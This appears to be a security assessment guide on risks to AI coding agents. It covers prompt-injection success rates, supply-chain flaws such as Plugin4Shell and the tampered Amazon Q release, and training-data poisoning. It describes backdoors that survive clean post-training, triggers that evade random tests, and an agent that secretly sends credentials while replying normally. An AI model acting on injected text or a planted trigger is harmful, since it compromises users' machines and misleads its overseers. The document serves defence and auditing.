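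The September card used a larger set of 1,804 attacks. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most other companies' models. Anthropic published these comparisons, but Gray Swan ran the tests and tested Claude without the probes. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so even the September figures describe the previous version.

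An overall rate can also hide differences between kinds of work. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. In coding, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts only 0.3% of the time. The contrast was even sharper for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a 17.8% success rate on the first attempt in a graphical one. An organisation should look for the coding figure and check whether its agents also use a browser or a desktop.

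Buyers also cannot assume that the newest or largest model is the safest. The stronger trained attacker succeeded in 19% of attempts on Sonnet 5 and 91% on Opus 5, although Sonnet 5 is smaller and came out earlier.

### How far one text works across models

The fixed attacks show that some hostile text works on models from several companies. They can't show how common such text is, because Gray Swan selected the attacks for working across models. The Trajectory Labs test is more informative because its attacks were tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 and transferred to GPT-5.6 Sol, but barely to newer Claude models.

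The September card's browser tests help explain this pattern. Anthropic built those attacks against Opus 4.7 too, and they succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1. But when one of Anthropic's safety filters suspects a request for help with hacking, the product passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That happened in 11% of attempts, or about 120, which produced 20 of the 29 successes. The attacks thus worked roughly 17% of the time on Opus 4.8, the direct successor to Opus 4.7, and less than 1% of the time on Fable 5.1 itself. The two groups of attempts weren't identical, since the filter chose which ones to pass on, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an attack can lose most of its effectiveness within a few versions.

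The exact version of a model therefore matters more than its family. Text that redirects one version may largely fail on a later one but still work on a rival company's model.

The handover to Opus 4.8 also means that people who chose Fable 5.1 and people who chose Opus 5 can depend on the same older model during an attack, which a count of users by model would miss. In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5. With the stronger attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a compromise. Ordinary coding should trigger the filter much less often than these attacks did.

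When agents share a model, the same average success rate can also describe different risks. A 1% rate might mean that the text redirects one agent in a hundred at random, or that it redirects every agent in a setup used by 1% of developers. The expected number of victims is the same, but in the second case they may all belong to the same few companies, and running the agent again won't produce a different result.

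### Whether the weakness is permanent

Liu and colleagues, like David C, think the root cause is architectural, and they expect filters to remain a fragile defence until the architecture changes. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The review by Maloyan and Namiot offers some support for this. It lists six programs that screen text for injected instructions. Earlier reports found that fewer than 12% of attacks got past each of them, but when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defence, between 78% and 93% got through. The review should be used with caution, because it gives two different totals for the attack techniques it covers (42 and 31) and two for the defences (18 and 12). It also misreports AIShellJack's range, presenting 84% as the rate for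 stealing data and 41% as the rate for gaining lasting access. The original figures are 55.6% and 62.7%. Still, the sharp rise in successful attacks after they were adapted matches what happened when the stronger version of Shade was used against Opus 5.

Models are, however, quickly getting better at resisting fixed attacks. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% on the same attacks, and in Anthropic's July browser test the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 3.7%. These comparisons are sounder than comparing AIShellJack's 84% with a current rate, because AIShellJack and current tests differ in their scenarios, permissions and definitions of success.

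Both positions can be right because they concern different attackers. Nobody has shown that a model can reliably refuse hostile text written specifically for it, and it would be unwise to assume that one can when the target is valuable. But much hostile text will be less well prepared, and a model that resists most of it will lead to far fewer compromises. The fixed-attack rate is a reasonable starting point for estimating exposure to careless or outdated attacks. For a capable attacker who has studied the product, Opus 5's 18% rate with probes is a better figure to use. In the example of 10,000 developers, the September figures give about 40 compromises under the first assumption and about 1,800 under the second. The second number is probably too high for most real attacks, because the attacker had practised on the test scenarios.

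The recent evidence may not cover instruction files. Anthropic's July card defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, and the probes inspect those results. A file that the harness loads at the start of a session reaches the model by another path, and the model is normally meant to follow it. Low attack success rates for tool results may therefore not apply to the kind of file that AIShellJack used. An organisation can check this by planting a harmless instruction in such a file, as Day and colleagues did in README files, and counting how often its agents follow it. It should repeat the test whenever the model or the harness changes.

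## Checking the shared software around the model

A model that resists hostile text well in tests may still run inside a product with a security hole. One mistake in the harness, the editor that contains it, or a plugin can expose everyone who uses that software, whichever model they run.

### Old editor features in the hands of an agent

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding editors and extensions, collectively called IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) lists Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline among the affected products. Twenty-four of the flaws have identifiers in CVE, a public register of software vulnerabilities. Marzouk was most surprised that several of the attacks worked on every AI editor tested.

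These products come from different companies but share the assumption that an editor can safely read a project's settings and act on them without asking the user. Editors have long worked this way, and it was reasonably safe while a person decided what to open and change. But an agent can use the same features, and text in a project can redirect the agent. The IDEsaster attacks combined injected text with features that were working as designed.

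These flaws therefore belong partly to the first route, injected text, and partly to the second. Attacks would succeed less often against a more resistant model, but restricting the editor feature would prevent the harm even when an attack fools the model.

Nobody has published a count of the users exposed. JetBrains found a month later that 18% of developers used Cursor, so the number was probably large. A researcher found the flaws through testing, not from attacks on users. Each vendor had to fix its own product, so there was no single repair date.

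### One missing check in four agents

A plugin adds tools or instructions to an agent, and developers usually install plugins from an online catalogue called a marketplace. The marketplace can pin a plugin by recording the exact version users should get, so that the plugin doesn't change after someone has reviewed it.

In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI (Google's terminal agent) all requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report a normal installation. According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, the fix is one line that compares what arrived with the pin and stops if they differ.

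An attacker could use the flaw only against people who had installed a plugin that the attacker controlled. One attacker could therefore have reached far fewer than the "millions of agents" in AIR Security's headline, though that figure may be fair for all users of the four products together. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that GitHub's hosting service blocks the form of the attack that worked on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, so their users were at risk only from plugins hosted elsewhere.

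In earlier research, AIR Security says it showed that outsiders could take over 925 skills used by 134,000 agents, an average of about 145 agents per skill. Popular skills reach many more. A test skill that the company published reached over 26,000 agents.

The four companies responded very differently. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR Security's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September:

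| Agent | Repair | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR Security, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR Security verified on 12 August | OpenAI's release notes list "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub told reporters that its hosting service blocks the attack |
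| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR Security that it was retiring the product |

AIR Security told all four companies in June, so Anthropic's repair took at most about two weeks and OpenAI's at most ten weeks. Anthropic was faster, but OpenAI gave its customers more useful information. An administrator who reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install Claude Code 2.1.179 quickly.

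GitHub's reply, which Sakis found in press reports, is true but incomplete because Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. In November GitHub added a setting that lets administrators require Copilot customisations to come through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. This gives an organisation more control over where add-ons come from, but it doesn't check that an installed plugin matches its pin, and that check matters, if anything, more when everything arrives as a plugin.

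As of 18 September, none of the four companies had published a security advisory and the flaw had no CVE identifier, according to Digital Matters. An organisation that relies on advisories or CVE lists to learn of flaws could therefore have missed this one. Sakis cites a report in The Register that there were no known attacks.

### A tampered release of Amazon Q

A supply-chain attack reaches victims through software they chose to install. In July 2025, an intruder planted an instruction in the Amazon Q coding assistant's extension for VS Code, Microsoft's editor, to delete files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped it in an official update. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* broke the story. The attack came a year before Plugin4Shell, although AIR Security calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the world of AI agents.

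The cause was in the extension's build system, not in a model. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains that an access token in that system had broader permissions than it should have had. The intruder used it to change the extension's source code, and the change went into the next release automatically. In a companion notice, AWS (2025) said the intruder had obtained the tokens for two of its repositories.

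The tampered version, 1.84.0, came out on 17 July. CyberInsider reports that Amazon replaced it on 19 July, while Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, gives 24 July. The later date can't be right, because a notice quoted in SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) described the clean version as released on the evening of 23 July. The tampered version was therefore available for roughly two to six days.

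The number of people who installed the tampered version is much less certain. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations, but that is the extension's total since launch. CyberInsider reports that thousands of users downloaded the tampered version. AWS's notices give no number.

There is no documented damage. AWS says that a syntax error stopped the planted code from running, though Toulas notes that some people reported it did run, without causing harm. Amazon repeated to Fortune (2025) in December that the incident had affected no customer resources. The lack of damage is weak evidence for Amazon's safeguards, because a defect in the intruder's code prevented it. The intruder claims the defect was deliberate. A working version would have reached the same users through the same update.

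Amazon Q had another shared fault in 2026. Its plugins for four families of editor all contain the same background program. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says the program could run commands from a malicious project once the developer had marked it as trusted. SC Media reports that AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April and released a patch on 12 May. Most users received the patch automatically. The public notice followed on 23 June.

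### Miasma and files that run commands

Miasma is a worm, a malicious program that spreads from one victim to others. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (June 2026) found that the worm had used the configuration files of seven tools: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code, and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler, which download the libraries a project needs. Configuration files tell a tool how to handle a project and can sometimes contain commands. Some of the seven tools run such commands when a developer opens a folder or starts an agent session, usually after asking once whether to trust the project.

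Miasma did more serious harm than the other cases because it was a real attack with a working program. It searched for credentials to cloud services, GitHub and npm, and copied them to public repositories the attacker had created. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories, and on 1 June it warned that 32 packages published under Red Hat's cloud services name were at risk. These figures don't show how many people lost credentials, since some of the repositories may have had few visitors and others thousands.

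The tools ran the command without any model proposing it, so a better model would not have helped. Giving up coding agents would have helped only partly, since the three package managers aren't AI products. The tools were working as designed, so there was no single patch to wait for. Each project had to remove the files, and anyone whose machine had run them needed to replace every credential the program could have reached.

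### Three checks on the product

An assessor should find out who can publish a new version of each agent and extension, whether one stolen credential would be enough to do it, and how quickly the organisation's machines install what the vendor releases. Fast updates bring fixes sooner, but also bad releases, as CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 showed.

The dates of these incidents support a short delay before installing new versions. A company that waited a week would have avoided the tampered Amazon Q release. It would also have received the Claude Code repair a week late, in June, but AIR Security didn't publish the flaw until September, so the extra risk was probably small. Waiting is much harder to justify once a flaw is public. The organisation needs a way to install urgent updates at once, and a list of installed versions to find machines still running a bad one. AWS warned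 that the malicious code remained in existing installations of Amazon Q 1.84.0 even after it had withdrawn that version.

**Plugin verification.** The assessor should list every plugin in use, where its code is hosted and who controls the repository. They should also use a separate program to compare the installed files with the reviewed copy, and repeat the comparison after each plugin update. The agent's own report of a successful installation isn't enough, because the four agents in Plugin4Shell would have reported success even with the wrong code installed. Sakis recommends turning off automatic plugin updates where no fix exists. This doesn't remove the flaw, but it prevents an attack from arriving without anyone taking an action.

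**Automatic execution.** For each editor, agent and package manager, the assessor should find out which project files can start a command and whether the tool asks first. The documentation may be incomplete, so the assessor should also test this with a harmless command on a machine that holds no credentials. A trust prompt helps, but SafeDep notes that developers click through it without reading. Opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment is safer because it still offers protection when someone approves the prompt by mistake. Changes to files that can start commands should get the same review as changes to the program itself.

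### Telling a product fault from a model fault

When an agent does something harmful, the organisation has to know whether to replace the product or the model. These signs help to separate the two:

| What to check | Points to the product | Points to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model but keep the product | The problem continues | The problem stops |
| Run the same model in another product | The problem stops | The problem continues |
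| Read the session log | The action happened without a tool call from the model | The model asked for the action |
| Find out when the problem began | After an update to the agent, editor or a plugin | After a change of model version |
| Repeat the task | The result is usually the same | The result often varies |

Any one of these signs can be misleading. Plugin4Shell was in four products, so switching agents might not have stopped the problem, even though no model was at fault. If the instruction planted in Amazon Q had worked, the log would have contained the model's requests to delete files, even though the instruction came from the extension.

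The investigator therefore needs the full prompt that the harness sent, as well as the list of commands. The most useful test is to send that recorded prompt directly to the same version of the model, outside the product and with no means of carrying out its tool calls. If the model produces the harmful tool call again, the investigator removes any text that doesn't belong in the prompt and repeats the test. If the harmful calls then stop, the investigator traces where the removed text came from. Text from an extension suggests a problem in the product, while text from a file in the repository suggests prompt injection. If the harmful calls continue with a clean prompt, the model becomes the most likely cause.

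One run isn't enough because a model's output varies. Suppose a faulty model outputs a request for the harmful action in 20% of runs. The chance of missing the fault would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, with ten runs and about 1% with twenty. The model must also stay the same throughout, so automatic model selection should be off.

Even a careful replay may not rule out a backdoor in the model. The text that the investigator removed may have contained the backdoor's trigger, in which case the harmful requests would stop just as they would after removing an injected instruction. The wording of the removed text can help distinguish the two, because an injected instruction normally tells the model to do something, while a trigger can be an ordinary word or phrase. If deleting harmless-looking text stops the harmful requests, the investigator should suspect the model's training.

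## Judging whether a model could have been poisoned in training

A trigger planted in training could have entered the model at several points. Developers first pretrain a model, training it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, they use smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples and tasks to turn it into an assistant or agent. They then store the finished weights and copy them to the computers that serve customers.

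### Who could alter a model

| Who | Where they could act | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Web pages and public code that developers collect for pretraining | They can't control which text developers collect or keep |
| Suppliers of training data | Examples, ratings and tasks that a developer buys or downloads for post-training | The developer's checks on what it receives |
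| Insiders, or intruders using an insider's account | Any stage, including the filters that remove bad data | Access limits, logs and review by colleagues |
| Anyone able to change stored weights | The developer's storage, a cloud server, or a site that distributes models | Checks that the weights match the approved version |

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider poisoned data a bigger threat than direct changes to the weights. Crude changes make a model noticeably worse, which developers can spot by comparing it with earlier saved copies. The exception is a swap, in which someone trains a poisoned version separately and puts it in place of the real one.

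Banerjee and Aarne call an outsider's attempt to poison training data "spray and pray", because the attacker has to post text and hope that it survives filtering and has the intended effect. An insider can read the filters and prepare data that will pass them. They also suspect that developers check post-training data less thoroughly than web text.

Someone who holds a model's weights needs little else to plant a backdoor in it. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by Mada, describes planting a backdoor in five open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) by training a small add-on for each. AISLE, the security company that published the work, lists models from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM among the five. Large models are vulnerable too. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, is a contestant's account of a puzzle run by the trading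 firm Jane Street. It reports that the organisers had trained backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights.

In both cases people altered copies of the models, not the originals. The danger is therefore greatest for an organisation that runs a copy from a third party or trains a model further on downloaded data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

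### From code completion to 250 documents

Well before coding agents existed, *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that attackers could poison models that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types, making them recommend an insecure encryption setting. Directly altering a model based on GPT-2 raised the chance that the insecure setting was its top suggestion from 0% to 100%. A targeted version of the attack raised the chance to 73% in one chosen project and left other projects almost unaffected. The paper also showed that a weaker attacker, who could only add files to public code used for training, could influence the suggestions.

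With a targeted attack, a fault in every customer's copy may harm only one company.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when it met a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack failed. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

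The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. One person could write that much with a language model's help. But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues didn't put these models through realistic post-training. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. They left open whether a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action would need more documents.

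### A backdoor that survived training as an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this from beginning to end in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens.

All the later training was clean. The researchers turned each model into a command-line agent by training it on about 144,000 example answers, then on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on 200 automatically marked command-line tasks. An attacker who could only publish text on the web could not influence any of these stages.

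They then gave the agents about 1,000 test prompts in each of two conditions. In one, the trigger was ordinary-looking text in the user's own request. In the other, it was in unrelated material attached to the request, where an attacker would have to plant it. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt and looked for a command that would let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger in the request: any of 32 answers | Trigger in the request: single answer | Trigger in attached material: any of 32 answers | Trigger in attached material: single answer |
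|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the command. As with prompt injection, the single-answer rate is the right one for estimating the number of victims. If 10,000 developers' agents each encountered the trigger once, about 5,100 would produce the command in the first condition and 180 in the second. Fewer would run it if a product's permission checks or sandbox blocked some of the commands. The researchers didn't test this and only searched the agents' answers for the command.

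In the second condition, repeated attempts were again far from independent. If they had been, roughly 40% of prompts would have produced the command at least once, rather than 10.5%.

Each figure in the table is an average over three training runs, and the runs differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the trigger in the request, the any-of-32 rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. An attacker who poisoned the web this way couldn't be sure of the result, and a developer couldn't reliably estimate the risk from one experiment.

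The clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage made the backdoor more visible. With the trigger in the request, the 4-billion-parameter model's average any-of-32 rate rose from 30.2% before post-training to 92.0% after the first stage. In one run, the rate before post-training was only 1.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low early rates to the model not yet having learned the conversation format used in the tests. A developer who checked only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor.

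Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor either. On general knowledge and reasoning, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. On command-line tasks, the poisoned agents got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of answers, and the clean agents never produced it. Finding such a backdoor takes tests designed to detect planted behaviour, which the next section covers.

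The dose mattered a great deal. With the trigger in attached material, the results for the 4-billion model were:

| Share of the training text | Tokens | Documents | Any of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | About 500,000, at the length used in the smaller doses | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% |

Each row is a single training run, which is why the first row differs from the 10.5% average. The smallest dose can't really be more effective than one twenty times larger, so the last two rows are best read as "about 1%". The 1.4% in the last row is 14 of 1,000 prompts, and only 0.07% of individual answers contained the command. With 250 documents, no model of any size produced the command in either condition.

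The smallest dose contained slightly more text than the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used. Their documents reliably taught models to produce gibberish, but the smallest dose barely taught an agent to run a command. Together, the two results therefore don't show that 250 documents can take over a coding agent.

A large dose of poisoned documents wasn't enough by itself, because their content also mattered. With a second type of poisoned document at the full 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter model's any-of-32 rates were 3.2% and 0.0%.

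### What carries over to frontier models

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in every comparison at the 0.1% dose and showed no sign of levelling off. Banerjee and Aarne cite some supporting evidence from larger models. In tests on 24 models, the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones. Larger models are generally better at learning from rare examples, including those that plant a backdoor.

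The trend is less certain than it looks in the main table. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so they differed in tokens per parameter as well as size, from 167 for the smallest to 25 for the largest. In a few extra runs, the researchers matched the amount of text to the size of the model and used 50,000 poisoned documents each time. The any-of-32 rates were then 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. These rates don't rise steadily with size, but each comes from a single run, and the 20.8% is five times the average for the same size of model at the full dose, so they mostly show how noisy the results are.

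Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend. They planted a preference for one company over a rival in models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Before post-training, a 0.1% dose of poisoned data shifted preferences by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. After clean post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest kept less than 15%.

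One study planted a general preference and the other planted a backdoor. Clean examples may gradually correct a general preference because it can affect many answers, while a backdoor affects answers only when its trigger appears, so clean training has little to correct. This would explain both results, but nobody has tested it directly. For coding agents, I would give more weight to Hu and colleagues because they trained and tested actual agents.

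A bigger uncertainty is whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the text. For a frontier model trained on 10 trillion tokens, matching the main experiment would still take 100 million poisoned tokens if the number matters, but 10 billion if the share does. Souly and colleagues' results favour a fixed number for simple backdoors, but the agent experiments are too noisy to settle the question.

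Developers also filter their data, and the experiment bypassed this step because Hu and colleagues added the poison to text that had already been filtered. Graf and colleagues estimated how much a filter would catch, using simulated comments on web pages. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, the software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

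0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

They calculate that, at about this rate, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the data. The half million documents in the main agent experiment would take 2,000 times as many attempts, and a campaign of that size would be hard to hide from the sites involved. The estimate relies on one public set of filters, and large developers' filters may be stricter or just different.

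Filtering is a weaker defence against someone with access to post-training data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoned post-training data still worked after filtering, even when the defender knew the exact method and goal of the attack. A developer's statement that it filters its data is therefore weak evidence that it is protected against insiders. The tests measured a model's behaviour towards four chosen subjects, not commands or code, so they don't give a success rate for coding agents.

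Frontier post-training is also far more extensive than anything in these experiments. Many developers add a stage of training on selected, high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues don't know how that stage would affect a backdoor. Their agents were also very limited. They answered with a single command rather than working through a task in steps, and even the clean 4-billion-parameter agent matched the reference command exactly only 11.9% of the time.

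The planted behaviour was a fixed command, which a sandbox can block and an investigator can search for in logs. A backdoor that made the model write a different, subtle security hole into each project would be much harder to find. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining data could plant a lasting backdoor of that kind.

I would not use the 92.7% in an estimate for a commercial model. The experiment is good evidence that clean post-training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but weak evidence about how often strangers could plant one in a frontier model. The risk from people with access to the weights or the post-training data is better established, because the Jane Street organisers planted a backdoor in a model of 671 billion parameters. Insiders at the developer are therefore probably a greater concern than strangers on the web for a company that rents a frontier model.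 If a company downloads altered copies of open models, its first concern is the publisher of the copy.

### Whether anyone has poisoned a widely used coding model

Nobody has publicly shown that a widely used coding model was deliberately poisoned to harm its users, though two reports come close enough to be mistaken for evidence of it.

Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator argue in *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025) that material Pliny had published on GitHub entered the training data of DeepSeek R1 and let users get past the model's safety rules. They inferred this from the model's answers and had no access to the training data, though Banerjee and Aarne treat it as a confirmed attack. Even if Figueroa and Pliny are right, the material helped users break the model's rules and didn't turn the model against them.

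*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. Someone could have planted this behaviour, but the model could also have learned it from ordinary text about the two countries. Either way, it is a model-level compromise that gives affected customers weaker code.

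The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence against crude attacks, because somebody would probably have noticed a backdoor that often ran strange commands on thousands of machines. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor aimed at one company, since the poisoned models in the experiments passed ordinary tests and behaved normally without the trigger.

### What to ask a supplier

Customers can't inspect how a rented model was trained, but they can ask how the supplier would prevent or discover tampering. A supplier that responds only with good benchmark scores hasn't answered the question.

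| Question | What a good answer includes |
|---|---|
| Which model did you start from, and who has trained it since? | The exact version of the original model and every organisation that changed it |
| Can you trace where the training data came from? | Records that link each source to the model versions trained on it |
| Who can change the post-training data and the scoring of answers? | A short list of people, with a log of every change |
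| Can one person make a change and release it? | Different people write, review and release changes |
| How do you know that the model you serve is the one you approved? | Digital signatures on saved weights, checked at each stage up to release |
| Has anyone tried to poison your own training process as a test? | Who ran the test, what access they had and what they achieved |
| What would you tell us if you found a backdoor? | A deadline for notice, with the affected versions and dates |

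The first question matters most when the coding tool's vendor didn't train the model from scratch. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), guidance from the industry coalition CoSAI, warns that attackers can further train an existing model on poisoned data. A vendor that knows only the name of its base model can't rule out that this happened.

The questions about people follow OWASP's *Development-time threats*, security guidance that recommends restricted access, version control and separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying changes. These are ordinary controls for software, but a supplier also needs them for its post-training data, which is harder to inspect afterwards than program code.

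A supplier may have good reason not to answer some questions, since a detailed account of its filters would help an attacker. It should still be able to name an outside party that has examined the filters. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of a compromise, including the affected versions and dates, so that the customer can check them against its own records.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself can also check whether the weights have been altered since release. It should download them from the original developer and compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer publishes. A match rules out tampering after publication, but the model could still have been poisoned during its original training.

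## Testing a model for planted behaviour

Finding a backdoor that was in a model from the start requires testing the model itself, and how thoroughly testers can do this depends on their access to it.

### Three levels of access

| What the tester has | What the tester can do | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model as a customer | Send prompts and examine the answers and tool calls | Anyone with an account |
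| The weights | Run the model without limits, observe its internal calculations, and compare its weights with another model's | The developer, auditors it admits, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
| The training data | Search for suspicious examples and retrain the model without them | Normally only the developer |

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) sorts existing defences in a similar way and adds checks on a model in everyday use. Those checks can limit the damage, but they act only after someone has encountered the trigger.

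### Why random tests miss rare triggers

Suppose that one prompt in ten million contains a backdoor's trigger. The chance that 100,000 random test prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

A trigger that appears in one in 10 million prompts would come up about 100 times in a billion uses of the model. A tester would need about 30 million prompts to have a 95% chance of encountering it.

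A tester whose prompts include the trigger may still see no harmful answer. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the largest model produced the attacker's command in only 1.8% of answers when the trigger was in attached material. A tester who ran 30 million prompts would expect three of them to contain the trigger and, at that rate, would probably see no harmful answer. The calculation also assumes that test prompts resemble real ones. If the trigger is the name of one company's internal project, a general set of test prompts may never contain it.

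*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. It estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then uses the riskiest prompts to forecast the risk across up to 1,000 times as many prompts. With 100,000 tests, the forecast would cover 100 million uses. The method suits behaviour whose likelihood rises gradually from one prompt to the next. A backdoor may not show this gradual rise, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents behaved almost perfectly without the trigger.

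### What a customer can find

A customer can improve on random prompts by looking for a specific fault. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, a program that does this for models that complete code. The tester names a type of security hole and supplies 20 ordinary prompts that should lead to safe code. CodeScan then tries many possible first tokens for the answer and looks for code that recurs with the same structure across the prompts. If it finds any, another language model checks that code for the hole. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, because a poisoned model tends to complete the planted code once given its first token.

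CodeScan correctly classified more than 97% of 117 models, most of them with about 7 billion parameters. But for two of the three types of vulnerability, it wrongly flagged 11% of the clean models. At that error rate, if one in 1,000 models were poisoned, a scan of all 1,000 would flag the poisoned one and about 110 clean ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but is weak evidence by itself that the model is poisoned.

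When the researchers planted three differently written versions of the same hole in one model, CodeScan found only two. It also can't find a type of hole that the tester hasn't named, and a coding agent's interface may not let a customer supply the start of the model's answer.

A tester who doesn't know what to look for has a harder job. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. They had an AI agent question each model and make up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools, which had another model write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to just over half. Tools that examined the model's internals helped in some cases but did less well overall. Every model had a hidden behaviour,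 so these figures don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

One of the models overpraised Anthropic researchers' work but behaved normally with everyone else. The agent discovered this with a tool that made the model write sample user messages, some from users who said they worked at Anthropic. A company worried about a targeted backdoor should include its own name, project names and typical files in its test prompts.

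The tests should record what the agent does as well as what it writes. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained to send credentials to an attacker when the system date fell in a particular year. Its reply to the user was the same whether or not it had sent the credentials, so a tester would have missed the theft by reading only the replies or by running the tests in a different year.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

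*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether someone with a backdoored model's weights could recover its trigger. The benchmark has roughly 800 backdoored models, each with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The tester knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison.

The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. It generally ranked high where the backdoor worked well.

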